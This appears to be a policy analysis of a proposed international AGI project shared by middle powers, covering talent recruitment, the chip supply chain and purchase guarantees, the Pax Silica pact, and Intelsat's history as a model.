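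Most Chinese AI researchers who trained in the United States stayed even though they had reasons to leave. From 2018, restrictions on student visas left many Chinese researchers unsure whether they could finish their degrees, and American prosecutors brought espionage-related cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified themselves as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. An older study by Georgetown University's CSET found that nine out of ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years.

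Canadians or Germans might be more willing to leave the United States, since their home countries are politically closer to it and offer similar freedoms, but they have had less reason to leave. Recent graduates may also be more mobile. A doctoral student in Texas told KrASIA that about 30% of the AI researchers around them go back to China, though this is one person's impression.

A project may not need many returnees. The ten in the Chinese sample include two company founders, two leaders at large technology firms and five professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to start Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the strongest open-weight models. More recently, Yao Shunyu, a leading OpenAI researcher, moved to the Chinese company Tencent.

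Returnees can also make their colleagues, collaborators and institutions more productive, according to Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. But the gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics, and were weak or absent in the life sciences, so it is hard to say whether similar gains would occur in AI.

China's experience also shows how hard it could be for a new project to attract its first leading researchers. Sheehan told KrASIA that five or ten years earlier, researchers who wanted to do the best AI work had to go to the United States, but by 2025 there were many opportunities at the forefront in China, which now give researchers a reason to return. A partnership of middle powers would need to hire leading researchers before it had a frontier model to show them. It could offer them a large amount of compute, but they would have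 to trust governments to keep paying for it. The physics laboratory CERN, whose founders hoped to stop Europe's post-war loss of scientists to America, started with the same kind of promise.

India sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country, according to ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026), so it has the most researchers to call home. It would not be a founding member of either Intelsat for AGI or the European institution, though it could join Intelsat for AGI later. If the organisers of a middle-power partnership want to reverse the brain drain, they have a strong reason to invite India.

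### Who would refuse to work on a national project?

MacAskill's two claims have less evidence behind them than the claims about middle powers. The fall in migration to the United States does not show that researchers object to American dominance, because they may be staying away over visas or because they can find good jobs elsewhere.

The closest thing to direct evidence is an account from Ottawa in June 2026. In BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, a policy advocate says that staff at several frontier companies don't consider the American government a reliable, good-faith actor and want middle powers to do more. The reporter could not name the advocate, who was passing on what unnamed people had said on a trip to California. The staff were talking about regulation, and someone can want Canada to regulate AI without wanting to work for a Canadian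 project. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* is also evidence that laboratory staff care how AI is governed, but not that they would change employer over it.

A researcher who did object to American dominance might not find MacAskill's plan reassuring. The United States could still settle ordinary questions alone, but major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The researcher could join in good conscience only if they trusted Washington to respect those limits under pressure.

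American researchers at the companies that MacAskill's project hired could keep their colleagues and perhaps their pay, and would not have to become civil servants. But a purely American government project could remove much of their reluctance to join by hiring the same companies. Sharing the project would then help recruit only those who object to a national project's purpose rather than its working conditions.

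MacAskill acknowledges that sharing could also make secrets harder to protect. A shared project might therefore need stricter rules than a national one, and it would recruit better only if the goodwill it earned attracted more researchers than the stricter rules deterred.

Suppose a national project wants to hire 1,000 researchers, 100 of them would refuse, and 50 of those would join a shared one. Sharing the project would then add 50 researchers to the 900 who would have come anyway, an increase of about 6%. But if extra security rules drove away 60 of the 900, the shared project would have only 890 researchers, fewer than the national one. These numbers are invented. Nobody has published real ones, and plausible guesses can make the net effect on recruitment positive or negative.

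### Do countries need to pool to reach critical mass?

Abecassis and colleagues cite Meta as evidence that a developer needs a critical mass of leading researchers. Meta had plenty of compute and data, but in their view it struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few of these researchers. The example supports the idea that money and chips are not enough, but it is weaker evidence that governments have to pool their efforts, because Meta responded by hiring people from around the world.

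A company in Paris can hire Germans and Canadians without an agreement between their governments, and Cohere's deal with Aleph Alpha shows that firms in different middle powers can combine. A government partnership mainly adds the compute and long-term funding that would make the job worth taking. It could also stop member governments from bidding against each other for the same researchers.

Researchers also have to be willing to move to the project's site. Suppose a project needs 50 leading researchers and each of five countries has 60. If 20% would join a project in their own country, each country can recruit 12 alone. If only 10% would move abroad, a single shared site can recruit 12 from its host country and 6 from each of the other four, or 36 in total, which is still too few. A shared project with a site in each country could recruit 60, but they would be split into groups of 12.

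The blueprint proposes a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, so that researchers can work together. The Centre for Future Generations would put sensitive work in a central facility and spread other programmes among universities and companies across Europe. Either arrangement could create a new brain drain inside the partnership. A small member might pay its subscription and still lose its best researchers to the host country. It would get some benefit if they later returned or worked closely with people at home, but the host would have them there every day. A government that joins to gain researchers should therefore care a great deal about where the main site goes.

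### Pay, clearance and publication

Public-sector pay is a problem for any government project, however many countries sponsor it. The Centre for Future Generations says that AI salaries are highly competitive, while public bodies often have rigid pay scales. In early 2025 it reported that the EU's AI Office was struggling to attract well-known leaders and technical staff, particularly a lead scientific adviser. But the UK's AI Safety Institute had quickly overcome bureaucratic obstacles, and ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, had recruited its chief executive from the United States.

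High pay would be a small part of the total cost. The European budget described earlier allows an average of €500,000 a year for each of 3,000 staff. If 100 of those staff were leading researchers paid €10 million a year each, the institution would spend another €2.85 billion over three years, adding 9% to the €31.5 billion budget. Ministers would have more trouble justifying those salaries than funding them, especially if most of the recipients came from other countries.

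European law would allow a shared project to recruit researchers that a national one could not. The Centre for Future Generations recommends setting up the institution as a Joint Undertaking, an EU legal form for public-private research partnerships, which can set its own terms of employment. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for supercomputers, had that freedom but chose restrictive hiring conditions and nationality requirements. Other governments may also restrict hiring when they are paying for a project and want their own citizens to get the jobs.

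Security clearance could exclude more people than low pay does. In the European design, researchers on the most sensitive programmes would work in secure in-house teams with very little outside collaboration. If AI became dangerous enough, the institution might need to vet its staff much more widely. Allied governments have cleared each other's scientists before, including when British physicists joined the American wartime bomb project. MacAskill's plan would require the Five Eyes countries to extend their existing arrangements to Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

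In the 2019 NeurIPS sample, 31% of researchers at American institutions took their first degrees in the United States. If the country of a first degree is treated as a researcher's nationality, an American project limited to its own citizens could hire only that 31%. A shared project that hired only nationals of its founding members could hire at most 62%, which includes everyone from Europe and from all other countries except China and India. The true figure would be lower, since many of those countries are not founders. The other 38% took their first degrees in China or India, but many will have become American citizens since, so the rule would exclude fewer people than these figures suggest.

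A shared project could add a substantial number of researchers to those available to a national project that hires only citizens. But if it hired only citizens of its member states, it would have a smaller pool than private companies, which can employ people from almost anywhere. This may be the most important qualification to MacAskill's argument, since he lists regulated private enterprise among the main alternatives to an international project.

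Limits on publication would affect professors more than company researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 41 of the 87 Chinese-origin researchers who stayed in the United States worked for companies and 40 held professorships. Company researchers are used to secrecy. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as training code and dataset size for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Universities, however, judge professors largely by what they publish. The European institution could offer professors open programmes run with universities, but its largest models would probably come from the closed teams.

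### If AI does more of the research

All four claims assume that human researchers will remain scarce and valuable, but AI companies now report that their models do a growing share of the work. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, announced that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, as Help Net Security (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on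 the road to self-improving AI*.

AI could reduce the number of researchers a project needs to recruit. If AI does a fraction s of the research, the project can produce the same output with 1 − s times as many people. A staff of 3,000 would fall to 2,220 if s were 26%. If s were 80%, it would fall to 600, and each remaining person would support five times as much research as before. Anthropic's 26% is not a true value of s, because a person who supervises Claude is still working, so the reduction to 2,220 is probably too large.

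If AI took over much of the work of running experiments, a project would need fewer people, but for a while it would depend more on those who could choose which questions to pursue and recognise a wrong answer. A middle-power partnership could find it easier to assemble 600 people than 3,000, but it would be competing for the most sought-after researchers in the field, and losing ten of them would do more damage to the project. If AI eventually chose the questions and checked the answers as well, recruiting researchers would add little to a project's capabilities.

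If leading AI systems match top experts at AI research, access to the best AI would matter more than access to people. A company whose model speeds up its own research can use it before anyone else, while a new project has to build an equally good one or buy access. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that, in that case, countries that rely on following the leaders will probably fall further behind. A new partnership would face the same difficulty until it had its own frontier model. The United States, whose companies already have such models, would lose less if foreign researchers stayed away.

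The talent argument is weaker still for a project that starts slowly. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A partnership agreed at the start of 2027 that took three years to hire its staff would not be fully staffed until almost two years after that date. OpenAI may miss its target, but a government that joins mainly to gain researchers is relying on a long delay.

A project that intends to slow down at dangerous moments needs people who can recognize them. Members would still want experts of their own for this, because a government that relies entirely on another member's scientists, or on the AI itself, cannot check the advice it receives. Even a small country could benefit from having a few of its researchers inside, although they might not affect how quickly the project reached AGI.

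## What could members promise each other about chip supply?

A project with enough money and researchers would still need chips, and no country makes advanced AI chips alone. In his note for Forethought, MacAskill lists six commitments on chip supply that could persuade the United States to share a project. Their value depends on which firms control each step of production and whether they could supply more than they already do.

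### From design to data centre

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia is the largest designer, and Google and Amazon also design their own. Computable's *Nederland sluit zich aan bij Pax Silica* (2026) also credits the United States with the software used to design circuits.

A factory then prints the design onto wafers, thin discs of silicon. The finest circuits require lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them, as Xataka's *EEUU incorpora a Países Bajos a la alianza Pax Silica* (2026) explains. ASML depends on optics from the German firm Zeiss and on American components and software. Japanese firms supply many of the materials and other machines a chip factory needs.

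The factory that makes an AI chip is usually in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*, the Taiwanese company TSMC took 38% of the $320 billion that companies earned in 2025 from making chips for others. That share understates its position in AI, because the total includes many simpler chips, and no rival makes the most advanced ones in comparable volume. Samsung is the obvious alternative, but fewer than half of the chips it made with its newest process worked.

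An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung are leading suppliers. The last difficult step is advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory in one module. Nvidia's Rubin, for example, combines two large processors with eight stacks of memory. TSMC has about 95% of the advanced packaging market, according to New York Times reporting summarised in UDN's *美拚半導體…先進封裝成瓶頸 台積CoWoS技術占了95%市場*. The United States has about 3% of the world's chip packaging capacity. TSMC's Arizona factory sends its chips back to Taiwan for packaging, and will not have CoWoS, the company's main packaging technology, until 2028 or 2029. The finished modules go into servers, most of which go to American data centres.

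TSMC's share of packaging may fall slightly. The research firm DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 85.8% of the 26 million high-end AI chips that cloud companies will receive in 2027, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. Some of Amazon's chips will use Intel's packaging from the first half of 2027, and some of Google's will from 2028.

China is also part of the chain. The Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* puts China's share at about 60% of the world's rare-earth mining, 90% of the processing and 94% of the production of permanent magnets, which are used in chipmaking machines and many other products. Beijing has suspended its export controls on rare earths only until 10 January 2027. Even a complete agreement among the other countries would leave them exposed to Chinese restrictions on rare earths.

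### How short is supply?

In June 2026, analysts put TSMC's packaging capacity about 30% below demand. By October, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, the company was considering raising packaging prices by up to 20%, and customers who wanted advanced wafers beyond their allotment might have to pay up to 25% more. Chipmaking machines that used to arrive three to six months after an order were taking up to eight months. In July, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated.

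The packaging shortage could ease during 2027. Industry estimates put TSMC's capacity at just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and its target for 2027 at 227,000. If capacity rose steadily between those levels during 2027, it would average about 167,000. DIGITIMES expects customers to want about 180,000 a month, which would leave a 7% shortfall. The two sets of figures come from different analysts, and demand has exceeded forecasts before. But a promise of priority is worth most during a shortage, and a project that took three years to negotiate might secure that priority only after the shortage had eased.

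### The six commitments

MacAskill names the commitments but mostly leaves open who would sign them and how. This table gives one plausible way to put each into practice:

| Commitment | Who makes it | Instrument | What the supplier gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place in the queue | Chip designers and TSMC | A priority law for domestic firms, contracts for foreign ones | A higher price, or compensation for delaying other customers |
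| Guaranteed quantities | The same firms | Long-term supply contracts | Predictable income |
| Sales only to the project | Chip designers, backed by their governments | Exclusive contracts or a ban on other sales | Orders large enough to replace its other customers |
| Refusal to supply outsiders | Governments | Export controls | Nothing directly, so it needs new customers elsewhere |
| Protection of suppliers | Firms, with help from governments | Security rules or contract terms | Fewer thefts and stoppages, but higher costs |
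| More capacity | ASML, TSMC and other manufacturers | Purchase guarantees | Less risk of paying for an idle factory |

The United States could use the Defense Production Act to put a project first in the queue, because the act can require companies to complete government orders before any others, as Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The act applies to Nvidia but not to TSMC's factories in Taiwan. MacAskill also wants Nvidia to be first in line at TSMC, which would require a contract or the Taiwanese government's help. Nvidia is already TSMC's largest packaging customer, so the change might be small.

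When TSMC moves one customer forward, others have to wait longer. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in October that his first priority was to help customers bring their products to market smoothly, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. If TSMC made Google or Amazon wait for a government project, they would have another reason to take their business to Intel. The project would therefore have to compensate TSMC for the lost goodwill as well as pay for the chips.

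MacAskill also wants guaranteed quantities of chips, because being first in the queue does not determine how many the project gets. Belfield estimates that a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, which he thinks possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. If the figure is 30 million and each new chip does the work of five H100s, the project would need 6 million chips, or 23% of the high-end AI chips that DIGITIMES expects cloud companies to receive in 2027. The contract would have to specify the chip generation and delivery dates as well as the number, because chips go out of date within a few years.

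The third commitment, which MacAskill raises as a possibility, is to sell sufficiently advanced chips only to the project. During the Second World War, the United States and Britain set up a joint trust to buy up uranium for a similar reason. A narrow ban on other sales would spare phones and laptops, since Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips were less than 1% of all high-end chips. But the project would have to replace the orders of every cloud company. At an invented average price of $25,000, the 26 million chips of 2027 would cost $650 billion. A project planning trillion-dollar training runs could conceivably spend that much. A smaller project would leave suppliers with unsold chips, and the suppliers would probably fight the ban.

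A promise not to supply chips to outsiders may be the easiest to write into a treaty, because governments already use export controls to stop their firms from doing so. Belfield thinks governments could start enforcing it with a register of chips based on reports from only six companies, and later require chips whose response time to a signal reveals their location. But suppliers would lose customers, and MacAskill relies on a huge rise in demand elsewhere to make up for the lost sales.

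The Dutch government has been reluctant to let Washington decide whom ASML may supply. An American bill, the MATCH Act, would cut ASML off from American components, software and customers unless it stopped servicing even the machines it has already delivered to China. The dispute concerns older lithography machines, because ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). In June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain pact, in the same week that his government was lobbying against the bill, according to Gore-Langton's *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (2026). His government formally rejected the bill in November, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

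Sjoerdsma held that each country is responsible for its own laws. A shared project might suit him better than an American statute. Under MacAskill's draft, the United States could not cut a country off from AI-related trade by deciding alone that it was not in good standing. The Netherlands would have a vote as a founder, but it could be outvoted, and ASML would then lose that country as a customer.

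MacAskill would require suppliers to have stronger defences, for example against cyberattacks. A firm will normally spend only as much on preventing theft and stoppages as its own losses justify. If one stopped factory would delay the whole project, members have more to lose than the firm does, so it would be reasonable for them to pay for the extra protection.

### How a purchase guarantee would work

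The remaining commitment, to expand capacity, is the only one that could give the project more chips without taking them from someone else. MacAskill suggests a purchase guarantee, in which governments make a binding promise to buy a very large number of chips at a future date. This would reduce the uncertainty for Nvidia and TSMC and encourage them to build capacity now.

Suppose a plant costs $20 billion. It will earn $30 billion if demand is high and nothing otherwise, and there is a 60% chance that demand will be high. Expected revenue is 0.6 × $30 billion, or $18 billion. That is less than the plant costs, so the firm doesn't build it.

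The project's members now promise to buy the plant's output for $22 billion if demand is low. The firm's expected revenue rises to $18 billion + 0.4 × $22 billion, or $26.8 billion, so it builds the plant. The members pay only if demand is low, so their expected outlay is $8.8 billion. If they do pay, they receive chips that the project could use even if nobody else wanted them.

This guarantee may be more generous than necessary. A firm that cared only about its average result would break even with a guarantee of $5 billion, because 0.4 × $5 billion covers the $2 billion gap between expected revenue and cost. A firm that could not survive a loss would want at least $20 billion. Members could also close the gap with a $2 billion subsidy, which has the same expected cost as the $5 billion guarantee. But they would pay the subsidy even if demand were high, and they would get no chips for it.

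If members shared the cost in proportion to the equity they had bought, as in the earlier calculation, the United States would owe about $12.7 billion of the $22 billion, and the other eight founders an average of about $460 million each. The larger danger is that many guarantees would fall due together, because a collapse in demand for AI would put every plant in trouble at once. Ten guarantees of this size would cost $220 billion, and some members might have lost interest in AI by then.

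The guarantee is wasted if the firm would have built the plant anyway. In this example, the firm builds without the guarantee whenever the chance of high demand is at least two-thirds. At 70%, expected revenue is already $21 billion, and the guarantee would add $6.6 billion to that without increasing the world's chip supply.

TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 50% higher than a year earlier, and it plans to roughly double its packaging capacity in 2027. Late deliveries of machines may now be holding it back more than doubts about demand. If so, members would get more from guarantees to the firms that make those machines, or to TSMC for plants that open several years from now, when demand is hard to predict. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, said the company had not seen demand rise so much or change so often in 30 years.

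The guarantee would also have to cover whichever step is holding up production. If factories can make processors for 100 modules but packaging plants can finish only 70, another processor factory won't increase output. Firms already use long contracts to deal with such bottlenecks. In October, GlobalFoundries agreed to make silicon interposers, the layers that connect the chips inside a package, for TSMC in the United States. The contract is worth $2 billion over five years, but production will not ramp up until the first half of 2028. Government guarantees would probably take at least as long to produce any chips.

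### What members would get in return

Under MacAskill's draft treaty, members would gain the right to buy frontier chips, meaning the H100 or better. He does not list chips among the benefits for non-members in good standing. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, so the restriction would cover most of the AI chips in a new data centre. A non-member could struggle to run even an open-weight model at large scale on its own hardware.

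The right matters most to states that make no part of the chip, such as Canada and New Zealand, because they could not retaliate if someone cut them off. It adds almost nothing for the United States, which is home to the main designers.

A right to buy chips also doesn't guarantee that members will get as many as they want. Suppose the world makes 100 chips, the project takes the first 60, and members want 70 for their own companies and public services. Members then have to compete for the remaining 40, and some will get fewer than they did before the project existed. If the best chips went only to the project, members would have to use older ones. The project's priority therefore conflicts with its members' own needs. Expanding production to 130 would resolve the conflict. Without that expansion, a government should ask for a specific number of chips and a delivery date.

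States might also get access to chips without paying for a shared project. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states could import large quantities of the most advanced chips if they complied with international safety standards for AI. They would have to regulate their developers, but for a state that mainly wants chips, this could be cheaper than membership. Belfield acknowledges that such a regime would encourage smuggling and that some states would see it as unfair.

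### A chip project without Taiwan

Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group in the hope of attracting China. Taiwan could still apply to join later. The draft treaty invites it under the name "Chinese Taipei", which China and Taiwan already accept at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC).

This makes several of the commitments hard to keep. Founders can promise each other American designs, Dutch machines and Korean memory, but none of them governs the factories that turn these into finished modules. Until TSMC can package advanced chips in Arizona, the project would depend on Taiwan even for chips made in the United States. A treaty among the nine founders would have no direct legal force in Taiwan.

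The founders could try to get around the problem by signing a contract with TSMC. MacAskill would also let companies worth more than $1 trillion, which include TSMC, buy equity and share in the profits. But Taiwan's government would still control exports and might ask for a good deal in return for its cooperation. Taiwan relies on its chip industry partly to give other countries a reason to care about its security, so it might want a promise of defence, and such a promise would make Chinese membership less likely.

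The founders could instead put pressure on TSMC, which depends on their machines and on Nvidia's orders, but withholding either would also stop their own supply of chips. Moving production out of Taiwan would take years, as the packaging dates show, and Belfield notes that TSMC plans to keep its most advanced capacity there.

Belfield includes Taiwan in his proposal for an American-led allied project and does not expect China to take part. Including Taiwan would give members a much better claim on the chips, but China's absence would give up the safety benefits that MacAskill hopes to get from including it. As a compromise, members could leave Taiwan out of the founding group but sign a supply agreement with it on the same day, with fixed quantities and help with its security. Beijing might object to that almost as strongly as to Taiwan being a founding member.

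### Do existing pacts already provide this?

The closest existing arrangement is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed its founding declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended but did not sign, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. Taiwan, Canada and the EU came as guests.

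Qatar and the Emirates joined the pact in January 2026, and India joined in February. The Netherlands signed in June, as did the European Commission on behalf of the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August there were 25 signatories. Taiwan's status is unclear. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts it as part of the group, alongside 24 countries and the EU. His count would match ITIF's if Taiwan takes part without having signed.

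Pax Silica grew easily partly because signing commits a government to very little. In the founding text, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the signatories encourage partnerships, intend to strengthen cooperation and support trusted suppliers. The closest they come to a supply promise is that they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. Paulic, in *EU member states set to authorise Commission*, reports that the declaration is not legally binding and leaves the EU free to make its own rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed in March that Washington had attached no licensing requirement to the promised access. That makes access easier for now, but the United States could add a requirement later.

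On 15 November 2026, ten participants went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration: all seven original signatories of Pax Silica, plus India, Qatar and the Emirates. The full text is in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories define the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure on which AI supply chains depend, and affirm that protecting them is "a shared endeavor". They also resolve to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five, on:

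- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of AI in key sectors
- cooperation along the supply chain
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

Three days later, the Emirati state news agency still called the groups "proposed" and reported that participants had discussed what they could deliver over the next six months (WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026)).

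The declaration sets no chip quantities, no order of priority among buyers and no penalty for a government that cuts off a partner. The Hindustan Times reports that the signatories agreed to share a list of high-priority technologies, but the text only describes broad categories and does not require anyone to exchange lists. Of MacAskill's six commitments, the declaration comes closest to the one on protecting suppliers, but it sets no standard that a firm would have to meet.

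The signatories reaffirm that they should cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on refusing to supply outsiders, so each government keeps its own policy. Washington also acted alone on the day of the signing, when the Commerce Department released a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*.

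The list of signatories is a further weakness. Only two of the five supply-chain states, Japan and South Korea, signed in San Francisco. The Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan did not, which leaves out EUV machines, their optics and most of the advanced packaging. Leaving Taiwan off the list did not satisfy Beijing either. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said China opposed closed and exclusive groups in AI. China could react differently to MacAskill's project, because he would invite it to join and the signatories had not. But Taiwan's absence alone is unlikely to win China over.

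Pax Silica could still lead to firmer commitments. In the summer, Bean found few tangible results, but he pointed to plans for an industrial park in the Philippines that could package chips and for an investment fund involving SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the Emirati company Mubadala. He wanted specific agreements to buy critical minerals by the pact's first anniversary in December 2026. Those agreements would guarantee purchases at an earlier stage of the supply chain. If similar agreements followed for packaging or memory, states could secure more chips without sharing an AGI project.

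For now, a government can join Pax Silica almost for free and keep buying chips as before. A shared project would have to justify its much higher price by offering fixed quantities and delivery dates, with compensation if the chips didn't arrive. Most of those chips would still have to pass through Taiwan.

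## Did earlier shared projects give their members these benefits?

Governments have already shared the cost of satellites, a physics laboratory, a combat aircraft and a fusion reactor, so there is some evidence of whether members get the savings, skilled people, supplies and contracts they hope for. The closest precedent is Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill models his proposal. Intelsat had to turn a new technology into a service that people would pay for, and the United States could have built the system alone.

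### Why the United States shared its satellites

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man into space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. The country was behind overall but ahead in communications satellites, and one idea he accepted was a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that his government hoped to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did, keep them from becoming communist and spread American culture.

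It also wanted to prevent a monopoly. AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, was planning its own satellite network, and would probably have served the busy routes between rich countries and neglected the rest. AT&T planned to use satellites at medium altitude, which move across the sky, so a network needs many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 22,300 miles up, stays above one place on the equator, so a network needs fewer satellites and simpler ground stations.

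In 1962 Congress authorised a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to represent the United States and build a global satellite system with other countries. COMSAT raised money easily. In June 1964 it offered ten million shares at $20 each, and investors ordered more than that on the first day. TIME's *Wall Street* reported that brokers limited each customer to 50 shares or fewer. The sale raised about $196 million after fees, according to COMSAT's own tenth-anniversary history.

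COMSAT raised enough to pay for the whole system. Whalen writes in *Communications Satellites* that people at the time thought $200 million would pay for dozens of medium-orbit satellites. Carl Reber, who worked on COMSAT's finances, said in *Interview with Carl Reber* (COMSAT Oral History Project, 1984) that the company raised so much because it had no international agreement yet and might have had to pay for everything. It then found partners and chose the cheaper geosynchronous design. Reber thought in hindsight that about $140 million would have been enough.

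So the United States shared the system to get other countries' consent, not their money. Its partners promised 39% of an estimated $200 million, or $78 million, but they did not sign until August 1964. By then COMSAT had ordered its first satellite, in April, and raised the full $200 million, in June. The United States needed consent because an international call requires a ground station at each end, and the body that allocated radio frequencies gave every country one vote. Imposing the system would also have won the United States less goodwill.

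### Why Europeans accepted American terms

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that their technology was not good enough. According to a history published by the European Space Agency, Europe started much later than the United States. France and Germany did not launch a communications satellite until 1974, and used an American rocket. Europe's own Ariane launcher followed in 1979.

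The Europeans could still bargain together. According to a US State Department memo, a conference of 22 European governments invited the United States and Canada to talks in Rome in February 1964. The agenda included financing, equipment supply and the exchange of technical information. According to Forethought's history, the United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia to balance the European bloc.

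By the earlier test for joining, Europe had poor alternatives. It could buy service from an American system in which it had no say, rely on undersea cables, or wait a decade for its own satellites. Joining gave it a vote and access to some of the technology. Middle powers that can't build a frontier model face a similar choice, but open-weight models give them a fallback that Europe did not have in 1964.

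### What members paid and how they voted

Nineteen countries appear in the annex to the interim agreements of August 1964, reproduced in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each had a quota, which set its payment, its share of ownership and its votes:

| Member | Quota | Share of the first $200 million |
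|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | $122.0m |
| United Kingdom | 8.4% | $16.8m |
| France | 6.1% | $12.2m |
| West Germany | 6.1% | $12.2m |
| Canada | 3.75% | $7.5m |
| Australia | 2.75% | $5.5m |
| Japan | 2.0% | $4.0m |
| Twelve other European members | 9.9% | $19.8m |

Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but this looks like a slip for 61.0%, the figure that makes the quotas add up to 100%. The higher figure also fits the rule for newcomers, who could take at most 17% of the total, with every founder's quota shrinking in proportion. Under that rule, the United States would keep at least 50.6%, and so its majority, if it started from 61.0%, but could have fallen to 49.9% from 60.1%.

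The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of telephone traffic. They counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres as well as international ones, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American share.

The governing committee tried to act unanimously, and usually did. If it could not agree, a simple majority settled ordinary questions, so the United States could decide these alone once enough other members were present. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and the charge for using the satellites, needed the votes of the United States, the largest member, plus at least 12.5 percentage points more. Canada, Australia and Japan together held only 8.5 points, so the United States needed some European support. If the committee had not agreed on certain urgent matters, such as launches, after 60 days, the requirement dropped to the 8.5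 points those three countries held, so a united Europe could delay the first global system but not stop it.

The agreement also limited how much a member could be required to pay. If the system needed more than the original $200 million, a member could decline to contribute more. Other members could then pay instead, and its quota would shrink. If total contributions were going to exceed $300 million, all the members had to meet before the committee could act. Each government therefore knew in 1964 the most it might have to pay, apart from the cost of running the satellites. A founder of an AGI project would want a similar clause because forecasts of training costs differ so widely.

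### What Intelsat gave its members

Intelsat's members received a return on their capital. Intelsat charged for each unit of satellite capacity, and the price covered running costs, repayment of the original investment and a profit. Intelsat credited the repayment and profit to members according to their quotas.

Suppose the charges for one year came to $30 million, of which $20 million was for capital. If Britain used 8.4% of the capacity, it would pay $2.52 million and get back 8.4% of the $20 million, or $1.68 million. The difference, $0.84 million, would be its share of the running costs. If it used 12%, it would pay $3.6 million and still get back only $1.68 million. A member that used the system heavily therefore paid the others for the capital they had put in. This worked fairly smoothly because members could forecast their use reasonably well from telephone traffic. Nobody can forecast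 each country's use of AGI in the same way.

They also got a useful service quickly. COMSAT launched the first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965, less than eight months after the agreement, and opened commercial service between North America and Europe in June. Whalen writes that it had almost ten times the capacity of the undersea telephone cables at nearly a tenth of the price, but according to COMSAT's history it increased transatlantic telephone capacity by almost two-thirds. The lower figure seems safer, because the company had no reason to understate what its own satellite could do. The price to telephone companies did fall over time, by Whalen's figures from almost $100,000 per circuit in the early days to a few thousand dollars by the 1990s.

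The agreement set a target of basic global coverage by late 1967, but the last gap, over the Indian Ocean, did not close until 1 July 1969. Failed launches in 1966 and 1968 caused some of the delay. But COMSAT did not order the satellites for the global system until June 1966, and it planned the first launch for 1968, so the target had slipped before either failure. Even so, eight years from Kennedy's announcement to worldwide service is fast for an international project.

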